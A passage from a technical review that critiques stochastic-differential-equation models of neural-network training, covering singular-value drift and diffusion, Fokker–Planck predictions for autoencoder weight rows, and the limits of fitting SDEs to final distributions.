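−uₖᵀ(∇L)vₖ + D[(m − n)/(2sₖ) + Σⱼ≠ₖ sₖ/(sₖ² − sⱼ²)]

and the diffusion D. The noise-induced drift that they print is half of this, with m − n + 1 in place of m − n. A simple sum shows that the printed version is wrong. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, which noise increases at a rate of mnD. The drift above gives this rate, while theirs gives ½n(m + 2)D, which is about half as much for a large matrix.

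To find the final distribution, they left out the repulsion and assumed a linear pull on each squared singular value. The resulting density is proportional to

s^((m−n+1)/2) e^(−cs²),

where c is proportional to the strength of the pull divided by the diffusion. They describe it as having power-law tails, but for large s the exponential makes it fall about as fast as a normal distribution. In their experiments, the fitted curve had roughly the right shape but contained far too few large singular values. They blame noise that differs between directions, although the thin tail of the formula could explain the shortfall by itself.

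The diffusion constant has units of squared singular value per unit of time, so they set it to the squared gap between the largest and median singular values, divided by the number of batches so far. This estimate comes from the same spectrum whose spread the noise is supposed to explain, so it is not an independent measure of the noise. The gap also grows when the gradient strengthens a learned component, and it exists before training. A random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix whose entries have variance 1/1,024 has a largest singular value of about 2 and a median of about 0.81. After 400 steps with a learning rate of zero, there would be no noise, but the formula would still give 1.19²/400, or about 0.0035.

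The other constant has a similar problem. It represents the pull of the gradient but was estimated from the size of the batch noise. It would be better to draw many batches at fixed weights and compute uₖᵀgvₖ for each batch gradient g. The variance of these numbers, multiplied by the learning rate, is the standard SDE's prediction for the diffusion of sₖ.

Olsen and colleagues also forecast the eight largest singular values of one layer in an image classifier over 800 batches. The forecast was close until about batch 300. However, the algorithm receives the loss gradient at every step and adds up the changes that the gradient causes, which would work for a short time with any optimiser that follows the gradient, whatever the form of its noise. The algorithm also ignores mixing between the leading directions and the rest, which may be why the forecast later fails.

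A heavy-tailed spectrum may not require batch noise. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) cites teacher–student experiments in which large full-batch steps produced one. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) notes that in trained networks, the eigenvalues typically have heavy tails but the individual entries do not.

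### The density of weight-matrix rows

Bu, Kol and Liu (2025), in *Fokker-Planck to Callan-Symanzik*, worked with the entries directly. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on handwritten digits from 0 to 5. Its narrowest part had two linear layers, whose weight matrices had 200 and 2 rows. They treated each row as a point in the plane, drawn from a probability density, and used a Fokker–Planck equation to predict how that density changes.

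They took the drift from Adam's update rule but set it to zero whenever the loss was rising. They assumed a diffusion based on the learning rate instead of measuring the noise. For each epoch, they started from the density observed at the end of the previous epoch and advanced it in 100 small steps.

There were too few rows to compare densities of weights, so they drew weight matrices from the predicted density, passed the data through them and compared the outputs with those of the real layers. At epoch 5, the correlation between the two output distributions was about 0.98 and the mean squared error about 0.012. This is a good match, but the forecast restarts from the real network every epoch, so errors have little time to build up. They did not report a baseline that assumes the weights stay the same for an epoch. Different weight matrices can also produce similar output distributions.

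Bu, Kol and Liu conclude that drift dominates and that diffusion only blurs the density. But they compare rows of one network, which differ mainly in their starting values and gradients, so the comparison is poorly suited to measuring diffusion. Comparing replicas of the network would isolate the noise.

### What a final distribution leaves open

Most of these tests compare distributions at the end of training. For one variable with drift f and diffusion D, the settled density is proportional to

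(1/D) exp(∫ 2f/D dx),

the form that Corlouer and colleagues use for mode amplitudes. If D is constant, the density depends only on the ratio of drift to diffusion. If D varies, one can choose almost any positive D and then find a drift that gives the same density. All three SDEs below settle into a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.05.

| Drift | Diffusion | Average change per unit time at x = 0.5 | Variance added per unit time at x = 0.5 |
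|---|---|---|---|
| −x | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| −2x | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| −0.9x − x³ | 0.1(1 + x²) | −0.575 | 0.125 |

Short increments can distinguish these equations, but final snapshots cannot, however many are recorded. The centred squares of about 400 increments starting near x = ±0.5 would distinguish the first diffusion from the third. A settled run spends about 3% of its time within 0.05 of those points, so collecting that many increments would take roughly 13,000 recordings.

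*Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times* describes two runs that ended with similar tail exponents, although one first developed a heavy tail at step 5 and the other at step 190. An SDE fitted only to the final spectra could not capture this difference.

For Dyson Brownian motion, the most useful measurement is the gap y between two neighbouring eigenvalues. If they share a target, the gap has drift −Ωy + 2q/y and diffusion 4q. Its final distribution determines only the ratio q/Ω, but its squared increments give one estimate of q, and its average increments when y is small give another. The two estimates should agree if the noise has the same strength in every direction. In a deep linear network, some of the noise between modes is only one eighth as strong as the noise along a mode, so the estimates could easily disagree in real networks.

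The increments have to be short. With η = 0.05, b = 16, A = 1 and Ω = 1, the mean gap is about 0.1, and noise takes about 16 steps to change a gap of that size by an amount equal to the gap itself. For a gap one fifth as large, it takes less than one step. The repulsion formula does not hold for such a small gap, because it assumes that the change from noise in each step is much smaller than the gap.

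One could test the SDE for singular values in an ordinary network by measuring the gradient and its noise at a checkpoint, predicting the mean and variance of each singular value's change, and comparing the predictions with replicas trained from that checkpoint. The one-step prediction follows almost directly from the definition of SGD, so the comparison is more informative over tens or hundreds of steps. Repeating the test from a second checkpoint with nearly the same singular values but different singular vectors would also check whether the equation is closed in the singular values.
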